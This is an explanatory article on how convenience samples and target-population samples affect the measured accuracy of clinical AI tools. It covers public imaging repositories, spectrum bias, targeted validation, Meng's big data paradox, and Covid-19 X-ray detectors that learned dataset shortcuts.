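# Convenience Samples and Target-Population Samples in Training and Testing Clinical AI

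## What convenience sampling and target-population sampling are

A clinical decision support tool is software that gives a clinician or patient a prediction, classification or recommendation about an individual's care. Developers now build many of these tools with machine learning. They give a program the records of past patients, including each patient's diagnosis or outcome, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs match the recorded diagnoses or outcomes. They then measure its accuracy on other patients. The records for each step can come from a convenience sample or a target-population sample. A convenience sample consists of patients or records that were easy to obtain and have no known relation to the people on whom clinicians will use the tool. A target-population sample consists of patients whom researchers drew from those people by a stated rule, usually by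 enrolling everyone in sequence or picking at random.

Suppose a hospital wants a program to look for pancreatic tumours on the abdominal CT scan of every adult who comes to the emergency department with abdominal pain. One dataset for testing the program, the pancreas portion of the public Medical Segmentation Decathlon benchmark, is already online. It holds 420 scans from one US centre, 281 of them openly available. *State of Abdominal CT Datasets* (Danaei, Dehghanian and colleagues, 2025) lists its subjects as candidates for surgery to remove a pancreatic mass. The hospital would have to create the other dataset itself. It would collect the scans of, say, every adult with abdominal pain who had a CT between January and June, follow those patients long enough to learn who had a tumour, and run the program on all the scans. Most of these patients would have a normal pancreas, and some would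 have an inflamed one that resembles a tumour.

The benchmark can show whether the program finds a mass that surgeons already know about. It cannot provide a false-alarm rate because everyone in it has a cyst or tumour. A developer could add Pancreas-CT, another public set, whose 80 scans come from healthy donors and people with no pancreatic disease. But the test would then compare patients awaiting surgery with people without pancreatic disease, and it would still lack the difficult cases in between.

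### From intended use to enrolled patients

A study in the right patients starts from the tool's intended use, which states the patients, setting, moment and decision the tool is meant for. The pancreas program is meant for adults with abdominal pain in an emergency department, after the CT and before the doctor decides whether to send them home. The intended use determines the target population, which is all the patients on whom clinicians would use the tool in that way. No study reaches all of them, so researchers need a sampling frame, a list or stream of actual patients that stands in for the population, such as the scanner's log of emergency abdominal CTs. Inclusion and exclusion criteria determine who on the list is eligible. They might include adults and exclude people with known pancreatic cancer. The eligible patients who remain after refusals and lost records are the enrolled patients,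 and only they contribute to the result.

Chalkidou, Shokraneh and colleagues (2022), in *Recommendations for the development and use of imaging test sets*, advise researchers to set eligibility by the target population, such as everyone who attends screening, and never by diagnosis, and then to take patients consecutively or at random. A repository study tends to start instead with records that somebody else gathered for another purpose, and the researchers choose a use that the labels allow. They have no sampling frame drawn from the target population. The inclusion criteria are those of the original collection (fitness for surgery at one centre, in the pancreas example), and the intended use may appear only in the paper's introduction.

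The sampling method affects case mix, the distribution of patient characteristics in a group, including disease severity and the presence of other conditions that resemble the disease. When the tested patients do not cover the target population's case mix, the estimated accuracy for that population is wrong, an error called spectrum bias.

Accuracy has several measures, and all of them depend on a reference standard. This is the method, such as a biopsy, that researchers accept as showing whether a patient has the condition.

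- Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the tool flags.
- Specificity is the share of disease-free patients whom it does not flag.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease.
- AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the tool ranks a random diseased patient above a random disease-free one, so that 0.5 is coin-tossing and 1 is perfect.
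- Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies: of the patients to whom a tool assigns a 20% risk, about 20% should turn out to have the disease.

### What public repositories contain

A public repository is a dataset of medical images or records released for general research use. Repositories select patients in different ways. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs*, describe a two-stage selection at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They identified everyone who had a chest X-ray in the emergency department between 2011 and 2016, then took all the chest X-rays those patients had in the same years, for any reason. That gave 377,110 images of 65,379 people. Someone who came in once with a cough may contribute one examination, and someone with a long hospital stay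 may contribute dozens. People who had only outpatient X-rays do not appear. Specialists can overlook such a rule: Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, describe MIMIC-CXR as intensive-care data, although its selection began in the emergency department.

MIMIC-IV, a database of electronic health records, comes from the same hospital. According to *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023), it included everyone admitted to the emergency department or an intensive care unit between 2008 and 2019, except people under 18 at their first visit and a list of individuals who needed extra protection. Across the intensive-care stays, the average age was 65 and hospital mortality was 11.6%. The database has since grown to 364,627 people and 94,458 intensive-care stays,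 according to *M3*, a 2026 paper on querying it with language models. Whether a sample is one of convenience depends on its use as much as on the records. MIMIC-IV is close to a target-population sample for an intensive-care tool at that Boston hospital, though its records are getting old, but it is a convenience sample for a tool meant for a district hospital in Portugal.

Abdominal CT collections lean heavily towards cancer. Danaei and colleagues examined 46 public datasets containing 50,256 scans, of which only 20,559 were unique because curators repackage one another's data. A developer who trains on one collection and tests on another may therefore use the same patients for both. About three quarters of the datasets came from the United States, Canada and Europe, and common conditions other than tumours, such as inflammation and vascular disease, were scarce. For the 19 datasets with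 at least 100 cases, one doctor rated the risk of eight kinds of bias and found a high risk of selection bias in 57%. That figure is rough because it relies on a single rater. The types of patients scanned, such as candidates for resection, patients about to have radiotherapy and patients with liver metastases, are firmer evidence of selection bias.

The labels can also be wrong. Curators of the large chest X-ray archives could not ask radiologists to reread hundreds of thousands of films, so they used software to extract labels from the written reports, and such software can mistake "no evidence of pneumonia" for pneumonia. Rafferty and Rajan asked two radiologists to check 120 images each from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, a similar archive from Stanford. Each radiologist agreed with between 49% and 59% of the labels. The error rate across the full archives is probably lower, because the sample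 had equal numbers of each diagnosis, whereas "no finding" is far more common in the archives and agreement on it was 75% to 85%. The radiologists also disagreed with each other on about a fifth of the images. Still, the original written report supported the radiologists in 64 of 70 disputed CheXpert cases, which suggests that the software was the main source of error.

Some groups are nearly absent from public medical image datasets. *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* (Erdman, Heller and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 180 public imaging datasets. Where ages were available, children made up 4,558 of 489,743 patients, under 1%, compared with 4% of imaging examinations in seven US health systems. The team then trained models to detect an enlarged heart on adult X-rays and tested them on healthy children up to the age of ten. As expected, the models wrongly flagged an enlarged heart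 more often in younger children, whose hearts fill more of the chest. *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (2026) found similar gaps in 1.1 million public skin images. About 3% show children, few show the darkest skin types, and many have no recorded age or skin type.

Some types of examination are also underrepresented. *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (2025) reports that MRI appears in research competitions 4.4 times as often as its share of US imaging would suggest, while ultrasound appears about one-sixth as often as its own share would suggest.

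### The case for repositories

Researchers have good reasons to keep using these archives. A prospective study of chest X-ray software needs ethics approval, recruitment at several hospitals and months of follow-up, all before anyone knows whether the idea works. A researcher can use MIMIC-CXR after completing a course on human-subjects research and signing a data use agreement. This kind of access makes a lot of research possible. In *Research Topics and Trends in MIMIC‐IV*, Ho, Ben Salem and colleagues (2026) counted 1,150 research articles from 2021 to 2024 that used MIMIC-IV, which comes from the same hospital. Other groups can also rerun an analysis on the same records and catch its mistakes, which they can seldom do with a hospital's private files.

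Shared data also make comparison fair. If each laboratory tests on its own patients, a higher score may mean a better algorithm or just easier patients. On a shared test set, the difference must come from the algorithms. However, the ranking may not hold on other data. Rafferty and Rajan trained seven network designs on MIMIC-CXR. The design with the highest AUC on held-out MIMIC-CXR images, 0.893, scored 0.475 on an archive from the US National Institutes of Health, while the design with the lowest MIMIC-CXR score, 0.760, scored highest on that archive, at 0.741. The exact figures are not very reliable, because each design had one training run and the two archives label images differently, but such a complete reversal is hard to explain by noise alone.

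Pretraining is the stage where it matters least which patients the data come from. Developers first train a large model on whatever images they can find, so that it learns general visual features, and later adapt it to a narrower task and test it on other data. *Project Imaging-X* (2026) surveyed more than 1,000 open imaging datasets for this purpose. MedSAM, a model that outlines structures in medical images, draws on 26 public datasets and nearly 1.6 million pairs of image and outline. Breadth matters more at this stage than a match with any particular clinic, because a later test in the right patients can still expose failures. MedSAM would need such a test in children, since Erdman and colleagues estimate that its sources include only 14 children among 8,508 patients.

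### Internal, external and targeted validation

Developers divide their data into three sets. They fit the model on a training set, choose its settings on a tuning set, and estimate its performance on a test set that they didn't use in either earlier step. Machine-learning papers often call the tuning set a "validation set", which causes confusion because in medicine "validation" means estimating performance.

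Internal validation estimates a model's performance within the dataset that produced it. This estimate must be corrected for optimism, since any model partly fits the quirks of its own data. *Targeted validation* (Sperrin, Riley and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model for muscle injury in elite footballers. Its c-index, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the AUC, fell from 0.64 to 0.59 after its developers corrected it by bootstrapping, which repeats the model-building on random resamples of the data. External validation uses patients from a different source, and many researchers regard it as the gold standard. Sperrin and colleagues object that a different source may still be the wrong one. They call for targeted validation, which estimates performance in the population and setting where clinicians will use the model.

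Their main illustration is T-MACS, a model that predicts heart attack in people who arrive at an emergency department with chest pain. Its developers built it on data from one Manchester hospital and tested it at others in the city, which is the right evidence for using it in Manchester. A London hospital has a different target population and would need its own estimate of the model's performance, because Londoners with chest pain may differ in case mix, in how many of them are having a heart attack, and in how strongly the model's inputs are associated with the diagnosis. A rollout across the UK would need tests at many hospitals, with attention to how much the results vary. If they vary little, hospitals outside the study can take some confidence from them. Researchers have also tested T-MACS in Australia and New Zealand, but that study offers a London hospital little evidence, even though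 it is clearly external. Sperrin and colleagues conclude that nobody should call a model "validated" without saying for whom.

Often no suitable data from the target population exist, and evaluators must rely on results from elsewhere. Sperrin and colleagues call the differences between the tested patients and the intended patients a validation gap. Evaluators can describe this gap by comparing settings, case mix and eligibility criteria, or they can fit a model that predicts which group a patient belongs to. The more easily the model separates the groups, the wider the gap. Reweighting, which counts some tested patients more than others so that the sample resembles the target population, may narrow it. A gap in time always remains, because validation comes before use.

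If developers build a model for Hospital A using a large, representative sample of that hospital's patients, thorough internal validation can be enough, and a test at Hospital B adds little. The developers must also limit overfitting, and their correction for optimism must repeat every step of model-building. That is practical for a regression with a dozen inputs but slow for a deep network that takes days to train.

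Chalkidou and colleagues go further, calling for a test set that is wholly independent of the development data and drawn from several centres. Most of the disagreement arises because they are writing about national screening programmes, where the target population itself spans many sites. The rest concerns trust, since it is harder for developers to tune a model towards a test set they never held, even by accident.

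### Feasibility claims and deployment claims

A good score on a test set may support a feasibility claim, that the input carries a signal a model can learn, or a deployment claim, that the tool errs at a given rate in a given group of patients. A convenience sample can establish the feasibility claim, because the patients do not have to represent anyone to show that a signal exists. However, the signal has to come from the disease and not from a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in one dataset but has nothing to do with illness. Rafferty and Rajan showed that this danger is real by training a network to tell from the image alone which of four archives an X-ray came from, which it did almost perfectly.

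A claim about how well a clinical AI model will perform in deployment is an estimate for a particular population. It needs either a sample of that population or a convincing argument that the differences between the validation sample and that population don't affect the estimate enough to matter. *Systematic scoping review of external validation studies of AI pathology models* (2025) accordingly sets validation in the intended clinical setting as the minimum requirement before deployment.

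The early literature consisted almost entirely of feasibility work. *Design Characteristics of Studies Reporting the Performance of Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2019) reviewed papers on diagnostic image analysis from the first eight months of 2018. Of 516 studies, 31 had tested their algorithm on external data, and none of those had the design needed to show readiness for clinical use, according to Health Imaging's *A majority of AI studies don't adequately validate methods*. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review from October 2026, similarly says that results from that period established technical feasibility, often on curated datasets that differed substantially from the patients the systems would be used on. Practice has since improved, at least in some fields. *Deep learning and hybrid architectures for atypical and complex bone fracture diagnosis*, a review from August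 2026, found external testing in 11 of 40 studies and prospective testing in one.

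## How the choice of patients changes measured accuracy

A hospital choosing a tool wants to know the tool's average performance over the target population. For overall accuracy, that average is the proportion of patients the tool classifies correctly. Researchers estimate it from a sample. If they repeated the study many times, recruiting patients the same way, the results would vary by chance around an expected value. Bias is the difference between that expected value and the true average over the target population. Larger studies have less chance variation, but the bias usually stays much the same because it comes from the recruitment method.

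### Sensitivity and specificity as weighted averages

Clinicians often treat sensitivity and specificity as fixed properties of a test, because neither definition mentions prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease. But most tools detect some diseased patients more easily than others. Suppose researchers divide the diseased patients into subgroups by severity. The overall sensitivity is then a weighted average:

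sensitivity = w₁ × Se₁ + w₂ × Se₂ + …

Here w₁ is the share of diseased patients in subgroup 1, and Se₁ is the tool's sensitivity in that subgroup. Specificity is the same kind of average over subgroups of disease-free patients. The sensitivity and specificity within each subgroup depend on the tool, while the weights depend on who is in the sample.

A hypothetical tool flags 95% of patients with advanced disease and 60% of those with mild disease. Among people without the disease, it correctly leaves unflagged 98% of those who are healthy but only 80% of those with a look-alike condition. The table shows the results of testing it on 20,000 patients from a public repository and 20,000 from a clinic.

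| | Repository | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who have the disease | 50% | 5% |
| Diseased patients whose disease is advanced | 80% | 30% |
| Disease-free patients who are healthy | 90% | 40% |
| Sensitivity | 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 60 = 88% | 0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 60 = 70.5% |
| Specificity | 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 80 = 96.2% | 0.4 × 98 + 0.6 × 80 = 87.2% |
| Diseased patients flagged | 8,800 of 10,000 | 705 of 1,000 |
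| Disease-free patients flagged | 380 of 10,000 | 2,432 of 19,000 |
| Positive predictive value | 8,800 / 9,180 = 96% | 705 / 3,137 = 22% |

The share of the tool's flags that are false alarms rises from almost none in the repository to almost four in five in the clinic, and the share of diseased patients it misses rises from 12% to about 30%.

Prevalence explains only part of the fall in positive predictive value. Combining the repository's sensitivity and specificity with the clinic's 5% prevalence gives an estimate of 55%, still more than twice the true value. The remaining error comes from case mix.

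*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) gives a similar hypothetical case. A family doctor is considering a test for bacterial infection in patients with upper respiratory symptoms, about 10% of whom have one. One report compares 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 controls from the orthopaedic clinic, and finds that sensitivity and specificity are both 97%. On those figures, a positive result in the doctor's practice would mean a 78% chance of infection. Another report, from a cross-sectional study in the general population, finds a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, which would make the chance 50%. The doctor might well prescribe antibiotics at 78% but hesitate at 50%.

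If a repository records each patient's severity and diagnosis, reweighting to the clinic's case mix recovers the clinic's figures of 70.5% and 87.2%. Reweighting is simplest when the researchers deliberately added a known number of extra cases, and much harder when nobody knows how the patients came to be included. The repository must also contain every subgroup, because reweighting can't produce a false-alarm rate for inflamed pancreases from a dataset that has none. Finally, the repository's subgroup figures must also apply at the clinic. They may not, since "mild" disease in a repository is mild disease that some doctor noticed.

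### AUC and calibration

AUC depends on case mix, though not on prevalence, because it is calculated from the pairs of diseased and disease-free patients in the sample. In the repository, 72% of the pairs (0.8 × 0.9) match an advanced case with a healthy person, which is an easy comparison, compared with 12% in the clinic. The hardest pairs, which match a mild case with a look-alike, make up 2% in the repository and 42% in the clinic. If the tool gives only a yes or a no, and a tie counts as half, its AUC is the mean of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.92 in the repository and 0.79 in the clinic.

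Calibration suffers more. Suppose the developers calibrate the tool on the repository, where 96% of flagged patients and 11% of unflagged patients have the disease, and the tool reports those figures as risks. In the clinic, 22% of flagged patients and just under 2% of unflagged patients have it. The tool would therefore predict an average risk of 24% for the clinic's patients, when only 5% have the disease. Shifting all the predictions to fit the clinic's prevalence would bring them to 55% and 0.7%, which is too high for flagged patients and too low for unflagged ones, because the tool separates patients with the disease from those without it less well in the clinic than in the repository.

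### Why more data does not cure selection

The usual answer to doubts about a dataset is to collect more of it. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an identity that shows how little this can achieve. For a population of N people and a sample of n of them,

sample average − population average = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

where σ is the standard deviation, across the population, of the quantity being averaged, and ρ is the correlation between that quantity and being in the sample. Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation. It is positive when people with high values are more likely to enter the sample.

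To derive the identity, let R be 1 for people in the sample and 0 for everyone else, and let G be the quantity of interest, such as whether the tool is right about a person. The sample average of G is the population average of R × G divided by the population average of R, which is the sampled fraction f = n/N. Subtracting the population average of G leaves the covariance of R and G divided by f. That covariance is the correlation of R and G multiplied by their standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing this standard deviation by f gives √((1 − f)/f), or √((N − n)/n). Because the derivation uses only algebra, the identity holds exactly for any sample, however researchers obtained it.

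Suppose the target population is 1,000,000 patients, a repository holds 100,000 of them, and the tool is right about 80% of the population. The standard deviation of correctness, scored as 1 or 0, is √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4, and √(900,000/100,000) = 3. If the correlation between being in the repository and being correctly classified is 0.05, the error is 0.05 × 3 × 0.4 = 0.06, so accuracy measured on the repository is 86%. This small correlation means that the repository includes 10.75% of the patients whom the tool gets right and 7% of those it gets wrong, a difference that could easily arise if unclear scans are less likely to reach an archive.

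The 100,000 records estimate accuracy no better than a simple random sample of 44 patients, whose typical error would also be 6 points. Yet the usual 95% confidence interval for the records, which assumes random sampling, would run from about 85.8% to 86.2% and miss the true accuracy by almost 6 points. Meng calls this the big data paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

More records reduce the error, but slowly. With the correlation still at 0.05, the researchers would need 800,000 of the million patients to bring the error down to one point, whereas a random sample of 1,600 would typically come that close. Random sampling works better because it keeps the correlation to around 0.001 in a population of a million. In Meng's example from the 2016 US presidential election, survey data suggested a correlation of about −0.005 between reporting a voting intention and intending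 to vote for Donald Trump. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, are about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

Meng could estimate the correlation because the election revealed the true vote. Researchers with only a sample cannot estimate it, since everyone in the sample has R = 1. The usual adjustments for weighting do not help either. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out that the conventional "effective sample size" accounts for the extra variance caused by unequal weights, but not for any selection bias that remains after weighting. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) applies Meng's argument to machine learning, where developers often pool datasets hoping that quantity will make up for poor quality.

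The identity applies to averages over patients. It therefore covers accuracy, and it covers sensitivity if N counts only diseased people, but AUC is an average over pairs and needs separate treatment. The identity also assumes that the sample is part of the target population. Intensive-care records from Boston include no patients from a Portuguese district hospital, so for that hospital n is zero and the formula cannot be used. The error then depends entirely on how much the two groups differ, and adding Boston records does not reduce it.

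### Spectrum bias and the two-gate design

Concern about case mix is much older than medical AI. In 1978 Ransohoff and Feinstein warned in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that a test may look better than it is unless a study includes a broad enough range of patients both with and without the disease. They thought researchers might have avoided disappointment over two promising tests, carcinoembryonic antigen for cancer and nitro-blue tetrazolium for bacterial infection, by paying attention to this and keeping the reading of the test separate from the diagnosis. They did not use the phrase "spectrum bias", which later writers derived from their discussion.

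Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer the term "spectrum effect" because the differences in performance between groups of patients are real. The worked example supports this choice, since the 96% specificity is correct for the repository's patients and becomes an error only when someone applies it to the clinic.

They also used a simulation to show what causes the effect. Many diagnoses put a cut-off on a continuous trait, such as a fasting glucose of 7.0 mmol/L for diabetes, and every measurement contains some error. This error often misclassifies people close to the cut-off but not people far from it, so a test looks worse in a group with many borderline patients. When the trait followed a single bell curve in the simulated population and 20% had the disease, sensitivity was 85% and specificity 95%. When the diseased and disease-free people formed two separate humps, as they might if the cases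 came from a hospital and the controls from the community, sensitivity was 98% and specificity 99% at the same prevalence.

Studies with a two-gate design recruit people with the disease through one gate, such as a cancer registry, and people without it through another, such as a list of blood donors. A single-gate study recruits everyone the same way, for instance by taking all patients with a certain symptom, and finds out afterwards who has the disease. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* explains two consequences of using separate gates. First, the researchers decide how many diseased people to include, so the study cannot show how likely disease is after a positive result. Second, because they know everyone's status at the start, they tend to pick people whose status is clearer than it would be in practice.

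According to Rutjes (2005), in *Case-control and two-gate designs in diagnostic accuracy studies*, a restricted spectrum of patients can be an advantage early in a test's evaluation, because there is little point in trying a test on other patients if it cannot tell severe disease from good health. But to evaluate overall clinical performance, the cases and controls should closely resemble the patients a single-gate study would enroll.

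Excluding patients can narrow the range of disease severity in a sample even when all the records come from one hospital system. *Spectrum bias in algorithms derived by artificial intelligence* (2021) describes two ways of selecting Mayo Clinic patients to develop a program that detects severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, from an electrocardiogram. One compares severe stenosis with everything less than severe. The other compares it with no stenosis, which excludes the mild and moderate cases that cardiologists see in practice.

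### How large the effect is in diagnostic research

The arithmetic shows that patient selection can distort accuracy, but not how much it does so in practice. To measure that, researchers collect many studies of the same test and compare those that have a given design flaw with those that don't. The usual yardstick is the diagnostic odds ratio, the odds of a positive result in diseased people divided by the odds in disease-free people:

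diagnostic odds ratio = [sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity)] ÷ [(1 − specificity) / specificity]

A useless test has a diagnostic odds ratio of 1, and a test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity has a diagnostic odds ratio of 16. The relative diagnostic odds ratio is the average diagnostic odds ratio in studies with a given flaw divided by the average in studies without it, so a value above 1 means the flawed studies report better accuracy.

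In *Empirical evidence of design-related bias in studies of diagnostic tests* (1999), Lijmer, Mol and colleagues examined 218 test evaluations, of which only 15 met all eight of their quality criteria. The diagnostic odds ratio was 3.0 times as high in evaluations that used a diseased group and a separate control group as in those that used a clinical population. In *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2006), Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues repeated the analysis on 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses, excluding any meta-analysis that Lijmer's group had used. Only one study had no design deficiencies.

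The last column of the table converts each ratio into the sensitivity and specificity that a study would measure for a test whose true values are both 80%, assuming the design feature shifts the two equally.

| Design feature | Source | Relative diagnostic odds ratio (95% interval) | An 80% test would appear as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate control group | Lijmer and colleagues | 3.0 (2.0–4.5) | 87% |
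| Severe cases and healthy controls | Rutjes and colleagues | 4.9 (0.6–37.3) | 90% |
| Other case-control designs | Rutjes and colleagues | 1.1 (0.4–3.4) | 81% |
| Non-consecutive inclusion | Rutjes and colleagues | 1.5 (1.0–2.1) | 83% |
| Retrospective data collection | Rutjes and colleagues | 1.6 (1.1–2.2) | 83% |
| Selection by referral for the test | Rutjes and colleagues | 0.5 (0.3–0.9) | 74% |

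The figure of 4.9 is uncertain because it rests on five studies in two meta-analyses that disagree. The overestimate was severe for a blood test for gram-negative infection and much smaller for CAGE, a short questionnaire about drinking. The confidence interval includes 1, so the result alone is compatible with no effect. Rutjes and colleagues also used a method that widens the intervals by letting the effect of each flaw vary between meta-analyses, which Lijmer's group had not done. Still, the difference between 4.9 and 1.1 is in the direction that the subgroup arithmetic predicts, since the 1.1 comes from case-control studies that avoided the extremes of the spectrum.

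The worked example shows a larger difference than these averages. The tool's diagnostic odds ratio is about 186 in the repository and 16 in the clinic, a ratio of more than 11. That is possible but well above what Lijmer and colleagues found for a typical test. These averages also come from comparing different studies, which may differ in ways that nobody recorded. Such differences may explain why studies that took a random sample of eligible patients, which should be a sound method, had a ratio of 1.7, though with only 17 such studies the interval again includes 1.

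### Why bias can run downwards

The choice of patients can also lower a test's measured accuracy. Studies that enrolled patients because a doctor had referred them for the test reported lower accuracy than studies that enrolled everyone with certain symptoms. Rutjes and colleagues speculate that patients who obviously have the disease may go straight to treatment, while doctors never refer those who almost certainly don't have it, so the easy cases in both groups are missing. In the worked example, if referral cut the share of advanced cases from 30% to 10% and the share of healthy people from 40% to 20%, sensitivity would fall from 70.5% to 63.5% and specificity from 87.2% to 83.6%. The relative diagnostic odds ratio would be 0.54, close to the 0.5 that Rutjes and colleagues observed.

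Non-consecutive inclusion can also raise or lower measured accuracy. Early studies of a test may leave out complicated patients, which raises it. But if the reference standard is expensive or invasive, researchers may skip the clear-cut cases, which lowers it. Readers therefore can't safely assume that the true accuracy is below the published figure.

Whiting and colleagues reviewed the literature up to 2011 in *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* (2013). They found consistent evidence that case-control design, disease severity, prevalence and demographic features affect measured accuracy, generally with stronger effects on sensitivity than on specificity.

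Sensitivity and specificity can vary with prevalence, even though neither has prevalence in its definition. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a 2013 analysis by Leeflang and others, which found a significant association between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity in about one in three of 23 meta-analyses. For each additional percentage point of prevalence, specificity fell by between 0.1 and 0.5 points. In the studies of CT for blood clots in the lung, estimated specificity dropped from 97% where a quarter of the patients had a clot to 58% where four fifths did, while sensitivity rose from 69% to 98%. In the much larger collection of studies in Cochrane reviews, sensitivity also rises and specificity falls as prevalence increases.

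Accuracy probably varies with prevalence because the mix of patients varies too. Where more patients have a disease, they tend to have it more severely, and the people without it tend to have a similar illness, because another doctor has already screened out the healthy ones. Prevalence is therefore a rough guide to case mix, and clinicians can use it to look for the study that most resembles their own practice. But it is misleading for two-gate data. A repository that is half patients with the disease and half healthy volunteers has the high prevalence of a specialist clinic but lacks the clinic's hard-to-distinguish patients with similar illnesses, so measured sensitivity and specificity can both be high.

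### Evidence from AI studies

AI studies can have the same problems. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, a review from April 2026, describes case-control designs as common in early AI research and notes that vendors' datasets may contain more obvious disease than a screening programme would encounter. *Machine learning for medical imaging* also points out that developers commonly choose the test set at random from the same pool as the training data. The test set then reflects the way that pool was selected.

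Recent reviews of AI in particular fields mostly compare internal with external test sets, which is related to but different from the comparison Lijmer and Rutjes made. For early stomach cancer on endoscopy images, *Deep learning for detecting early gastric cancer with white-light endoscopy* (January 2026) reports a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 93% on internal data, compared with 82% and 83% on external data. For fractures on CT, *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* (February 2026) reports a sensitivity of 94% in 14 studies with internal test sets and 85% in 16 with external ones, while specificity hardly changed. The diagnostic odds ratio, also used above, was about six times as high on internal data as on external data for stomach cancer, and 2.4 times as high for fractures. The stomach cancer ratio is uncertain because the review included only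 four external studies and found signs of publication bias among them.

These gaps can combine the effects of overfitting to the training data, different scanners at the new hospital, and a different case mix. An external test set can also have the same selection problem as the internal one, and comparing the two then won't reveal it. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy of radiomics, deep learning, and hybrid AI* (July 2026) covers programs that judge from CT how invasive a lung nodule is. Externally validated studies had an AUC of 0.91, against 0.92 for the others. The small difference could mean that the programs generalise well, or that the internal and external test sets share a selection problem. Pathologists need tissue to judge invasiveness, so the patients in both sets had probably undergone surgery. If so, neither set represents everyone with a nodule on a scan.

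The size of spectrum bias also depends on whether the test can mistake similar conditions for the target disease. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* (November 2026) examined a laboratory test that detects the DNA of the tuberculosis bacterium. When its reviewers removed the four studies with overt control groups, accuracy barely changed, and specificity in the remaining five was 99%. Five studies are too few to be conclusive, but the result makes sense. A spinal tumour may resemble tuberculosis on a scan, but it contains no tuberculosis DNA, so using healthy or ill controls makes little difference to this test's measured accuracy. A program that reads scans could mistake the tumour for tuberculosis, so the choice of controls matters more.

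## Covid-19 detectors built from merged public data

In the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, many research groups trained programs to recognise the disease on chest X-rays and CT scans. Many used an extreme version of the two-gate design, taking every infected patient from one source and everyone else from another. An image often carries traces of the hospital, machine and archive that handled it, so a program, unlike a laboratory test, could score well by recognising the source instead of the disease.

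### How developers assembled the datasets

In *Public Covid-19 X-ray datasets and their impact on model bias* (2021), Garcia Santa Cruz, Bossa and colleagues traced the data behind 201 peer-reviewed papers published up to March 2021. The positive images usually came from teaching cases. Radiologists had posted X-rays of striking cases on the websites of professional societies, the reference site Radiopaedia and Twitter to show colleagues what the new disease looked like. Other people gathered these posts into downloadable collections. The most popular collection, hosted on GitHub, was available by April 2020, and 68% of the papers used it. Nobody had enrolled its patients by any rule, and it probably contained too many severe and unusual cases.

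Developers then needed patients without Covid-19. About 60% of the papers used archives from before the pandemic, mostly as a source of these controls. The most common choice was a set of X-rays of children aged one to five from Guangzhou, China. The Covid-19 patients were mostly adults from other countries, so a network trained on the two together could do well by distinguishing children from adults.

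Next, people merged the positive and negative images and released the result under a new name, often on the data-science site Kaggle. About a third of the papers used one of these merged sets. Some merged sets contained earlier merged sets, and a developer who downloaded one often could not tell where each image came from.

Finally, researchers combined the downloaded datasets again. One Kaggle dataset held the same cases as the GitHub collection, but some groups merged the two as if they contained different patients. Another group trained on the GitHub collection and validated on a set from Hannover that the collection already included. In both situations, a model can score well on an X-ray because it memorized that image during training.

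Better data existed by the end of the period. Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues found that nine of more than a hundred datasets had enough documentation to judge their risk of bias. Only one of the nine appeared in more than two of the 201 papers, and it was the worst documented of the nine. The nine were little used partly because none appeared in the literature before November 2020.

### The 2021 review

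Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning*, reviewed models for diagnosing Covid-19 or predicting its course from chest images. They searched for papers and preprints from January to early October 2020, found 2,212, and kept 415 after reading titles and abstracts. They then dropped papers that didn't describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, which left 61 in the first version of the review and 62 in the 2021 journal version. They judged none of the models fit for clinical use.

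In the first version, the reviewers used PROBAST, a checklist for studies of prediction models, to rate the risk of bias from the choice of participants. They rated it high in 45 of the 61 studies, unclear in 10 and low in 6. They gave three main reasons. Anyone could upload images to some of the public collections, so nobody could be sure that the patients had Covid-19. Some studies used part of a dataset without explaining what they had left out. In some, the patients with and without the disease differed greatly in age or other characteristics. Sixteen of the 61 studies used the Guangzhou children as controls, often without mentioning that they were children.

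Public data can't explain all the high-risk studies. Only 32 of the studies used any, so at least 13 of the 45 high-risk studies relied entirely on private records. A hospital's own records are still a convenience sample if researchers select the patients carelessly.

Roberts and colleagues called the merged releases "Frankenstein datasets" because they combined parts of other datasets. They found that this merging could undermine external validation, the usual safeguard. Thirteen studies reported an external test, but in one of them the "external" dataset included both training datasets.

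### What the models had learned

Maguolo and Nanni, whose work both reviews cite, removed the lung region from X-rays and trained networks on what remained. The networks could still tell which dataset an image came from, with an AUC between 0.92 and nearly 1. They could also predict Covid-19 with an AUC of 0.68.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee used complete images in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021). According to the University of Washington's Allen School, where they worked, they trained several deep networks on a dataset built like those in the published papers. The networks performed well on held-out images from that dataset, but their accuracy fell by half on a second dataset that represented new hospitals.

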